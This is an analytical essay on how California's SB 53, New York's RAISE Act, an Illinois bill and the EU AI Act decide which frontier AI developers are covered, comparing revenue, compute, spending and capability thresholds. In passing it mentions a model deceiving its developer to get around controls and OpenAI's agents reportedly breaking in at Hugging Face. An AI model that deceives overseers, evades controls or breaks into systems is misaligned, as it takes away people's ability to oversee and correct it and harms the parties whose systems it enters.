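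An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. Google therefore couldn't avoid the revenue test by moving its AI research into a subsidiary with no sales. Microsoft's revenue probably doesn't count toward OpenAI's total, because a stake of about 27% doesn't normally give control.

None of the three state laws defines "gross revenues", which could matter to a developer near the $500 million threshold. Suppose customers spend $600 million on a developer's models through a cloud provider, and the developer receives 20% of it, or $120 million. The developer is above the threshold if it books the whole amount, as Anthropic does, but well below it if it books only its own share, as OpenAI does. A court might decide that "gross" requires booking the whole amount, but this is unclear from the laws' wording. The question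 no longer affects OpenAI or Anthropic because both are far above the threshold.

Frontier developers with less revenue have fewer duties. In California they must publish basic facts about each model they release, such as its intended uses, and must report serious incidents. They must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or retaliate against whistleblowers. But SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so the state couldn't use that law to fine a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue for failing to report an incident.

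The EU has two computing thresholds. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that 10^23 operations is a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose. General-purpose models have duties such as technical documentation. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and adds the stricter duties in the table. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on other criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, such as the size of the model and its training data.

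### Why legislators measured size

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. Its instructions for the review show that legislators wanted developers to be able to work out early, ideally before training begins, whether the law will apply to them. Legislators also wanted the calculation to be simple and possible for outsiders to check, and they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

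A threshold based on what a model can do would be harder to apply, because there is no agreed test. SB 53 requires each large developer to define its own capability thresholds in its framework and follow them. California's attorney general can then enforce a promise like OpenAI's rule about halting development of a Critical model.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development less than two months after the law took effect. The law may not have influenced that decision, but it didn't prevent it. The penalties are also small relative to large developers' revenue. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and OpenAI took in that much about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's maximum rises to $3 million after the first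 violation.

The exact thresholds came partly from political bargaining. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. Business groups had opposed the bill or asked for changes, while Anthropic supported it.

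The Illinois bill, as passed by the state Senate, brings back audits by requiring a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent a developer from paying more for a favourable report, but the hope of being hired again may still influence the auditor.

New York replaced its computing threshold with a revenue threshold. The original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to DLA Piper (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California law* reports that the switch reduced the number of developers with the extra duties and made compliance easier for companies operating in both New York and California.

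### How late a revenue line can be

Anthropic's early accounts show how a revenue test can miss a leading developer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, led the Epoch Capabilities Index that summer. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024. If SB 53 had been in force, Anthropic would have been below the revenue threshold in 2024 and 2025, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion would have made it a large developer on 1 January 2026, about 18 months after the model's release.

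Much of that delay comes from the way the law counts revenue. Financial Express gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2025 as $1.16 billion, more than twice the threshold in six months, yet the company would have remained exempt until the following January. Other ways of counting would have caught it sooner:

| Test | When Anthropic would have crossed the line |
|---|---|
| Run rate above $500 million | Second half of 2024 |
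| Preceding calendar year above $100 million | 1 January 2025 |
| Last 12 months above $500 million | About February 2025 |
| Preceding calendar year above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |

The dates for the run rate and the last 12 months are estimates, based on a run rate that grew steadily to $1 billion by January 2025 and kept climbing. The second row uses the threshold in California's earlier draft. Raising it to $500 million would have delayed the law's application to Anthropic by a full year. But even under the earliest test, the law would probably have applied to Anthropic only after it had released the leading model.

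The delay did no harm in Anthropic's case, because SB 53 took effect on the day the company first qualified as large, but it could matter for the next company that grows as quickly.

The example also weakens the claim that outsiders can easily check revenue. Early in 2025, anyone relying on Anthropic's run rate might reasonably have assumed the company was above the threshold. The recognised revenue that would have exempted it became public only with the prospectus in October 2026. A regulator could ask a private company for its accounts, but a journalist or rival could not.

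Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been below the state laws' computing threshold too. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations even now. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet used less than that, it would not have subjected Anthropic to any duties under these laws, whatever the company's revenue, even though it was the best model of its time.

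### A laboratory with no sales, and a model with no customers

Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells nothing. Investment isn't revenue, so the laboratory is not a large developer unless an investor with enough revenue controls it. It doesn't need a safety framework or have to send the state a summary of its risk assessments. Since it hasn't released the model, it doesn't have to publish the basic facts about it either. It would still have to report a serious incident, but California couldn't fine it for failing to do so.

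I think the worst gap in the state laws is that they exempt companies below a revenue threshold. A company that earns nothing may be at least as capable as one with $600 million in sales, and it has fewer customers who might notice a problem. Legislators wanted to spare companies that can't afford compliance, but a company with no revenue can still afford it if it has $5 billion in the bank.

The state laws deal better with a rich developer that keeps its best model to itself. If its older products bring in more than $500 million a year, its framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. These summaries are confidential,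 and the developer must publish a report on a particular model only once it offers that model to outsiders. A developer could therefore use a model internally for a year without the public knowing, although the state would know.

The EU's rules are weaker here. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the law covers only models that a company places on the EU market, not models used for research or development before then. A model used only to speed up its developer's own research would seem to fall outside the systemic-risk rules, however much computing went into it.

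Even the states' incident rules might miss serious problems with an unreleased model. Legislators narrowed SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, so most kinds require a death, an injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage). The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, unless it happens during a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

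Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face under that exception. The reports are confidential, so the public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

### What a computing threshold catches

A computing threshold can apply much earlier than a revenue threshold. SB 53 covers a developer that has started training a frontier model and intends to use enough computing to pass the threshold. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so a developer should know that it will be covered before it has a model or any customers.

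The laws also count computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold simply by splitting training into stages. For example, a developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

Computing thresholds are harder to apply to distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher and another 2 × 10^25 to train a smaller student. The state laws add up the computing for modifications to an existing model, but don't clearly count the teacher's computing toward a separate student's total. The company remains a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, though it might not have to report on the student. A rival that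 bought the teacher's answers and trained a similar student would never have exceeded the threshold itself. Some of the customers that Anthropic found breaking its rules were probably using Claude's answers to train their own models in this way.

Cheaper training has a similar effect. If a model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026, and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds every year, an equally capable model would look like this:

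| Year | Operations needed | Above the states' line? | Above the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

The rate of improvement is an assumption, and a slower rate would push these dates back. But any steady improvement eventually allows models below a fixed threshold to have a dangerous capability.

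Developers can also improve results by using more computing power while a model works on a problem. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score on the Standard harness more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort, with no increase in training compute. A law that counts only training compute therefore treats a model the same whether it answers quickly or runs for days.

Training runs are getting bigger, so more models will cross the computing threshold. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will presumably be much less capable than the best models. A fixed threshold could therefore cover a growing number of ordinary models while missing a few dangerous ones trained with less computing.

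The EU planned for technical change more thoroughly than the states did. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when advances in algorithms or hardware make it necessary, and to supplement it with benchmarks. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft of California's law would have let the attorney general adjust the definition, but legislators removed that power.

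### Regulating the company or the capability

One alternative is to regulate companies by how much they spend on AI. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a US House bill that uses both spending and revenue. A frontier developer would be "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates. A "very large" developer would have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

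Spending is a better sign of ambition than revenue. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for 2024 imply costs of about $3.4 billion, or an average of $280 million a month. If most of this went into development, the company would probably have met the bill's spending test around the middle of the year, close to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its total revenue had probably also passed $50 million by then.

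But the bill keeps the computing threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier developers, so it might still not have covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because it also requires some revenue, the laboratory with $5 billion and no sales would not count as large. Dropping the $50 million revenue condition would fix that without burdening small firms, since no small firm spends $1 billion on AI.

Supporters of company-based rules can point out that many safety measures, such as security, the treatment of whistleblowers and the use of unreleased models, apply to a whole company, whether or not a particular training run crossed a computing threshold. However, what counts as spending on AI development can be disputed, and an unaffiliated cloud provider might pay for some of the work. A spending test would also miss a cheap model that is dangerous in one specialised area.

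Governor Gavin Newsom raised that last problem in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53 with thresholds based on computing and training cost. According to the Assembly committee, he warned that "smaller, specialized models" could be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. He was right about the weakness, but a year later he signed SB 53, which still applies only above a computing threshold. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might later need another law.

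A capability test would address this directly. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer would have legal duties however much the model cost to train. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies. Small firms would lose much of the protection that legislators wanted for them if every developer had to run expensive biology tests. If only developers who suspected a danger had to run the tests, they would have a reason not to look for one.

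The result of a capability test would also be open to dispute, as GPT-6.2 Astra's biology tests and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon were. A company facing a costly duty could take the dispute to court. Tests also come late, since a developer can't measure a finished model's abilities until training is complete.

Combining the two approaches seems better than choosing between them. A developer planning a large training run, or spending heavily on AI, would have to arrange outside testing, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. The regulator could also order tests of a smaller model that looked dangerous. The EU's system is closest to this, because models above its computing threshold are presumed to be highly capable and the Commission can also designate models below it. The law's explanation, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls the threshold "initial" and says that thresholds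 and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risks.

Federal law may prevent the states from developing such a system. In April 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that President Trump's policy framework called for federal law to override state laws on AI development. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

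### Staying under the line

It is not yet clear whether any developer has changed its behaviour to stay below one of these thresholds. The cost of doing so differs greatly between the two tests. Under the revenue test, a company heading for $550 million would have to turn away or postpone more than $50 million in sales, probably far more than a safety framework costs. A company heading for $505 million might stay below the threshold by moving some of December's work into January, which would delay its becoming a large developer by a year.

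Staying under the computing threshold could require a much smaller sacrifice. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stop just below 10^26, giving up about 5% of its training. The loss of performance might be too small for customers to notice, and if the developer had no other frontier model, it would avoid every duty in the three state laws. Regulators could look for an unusual number of models just under the threshold, but they would need developers below it to disclose their training totals, which SB 53 doesn't require.
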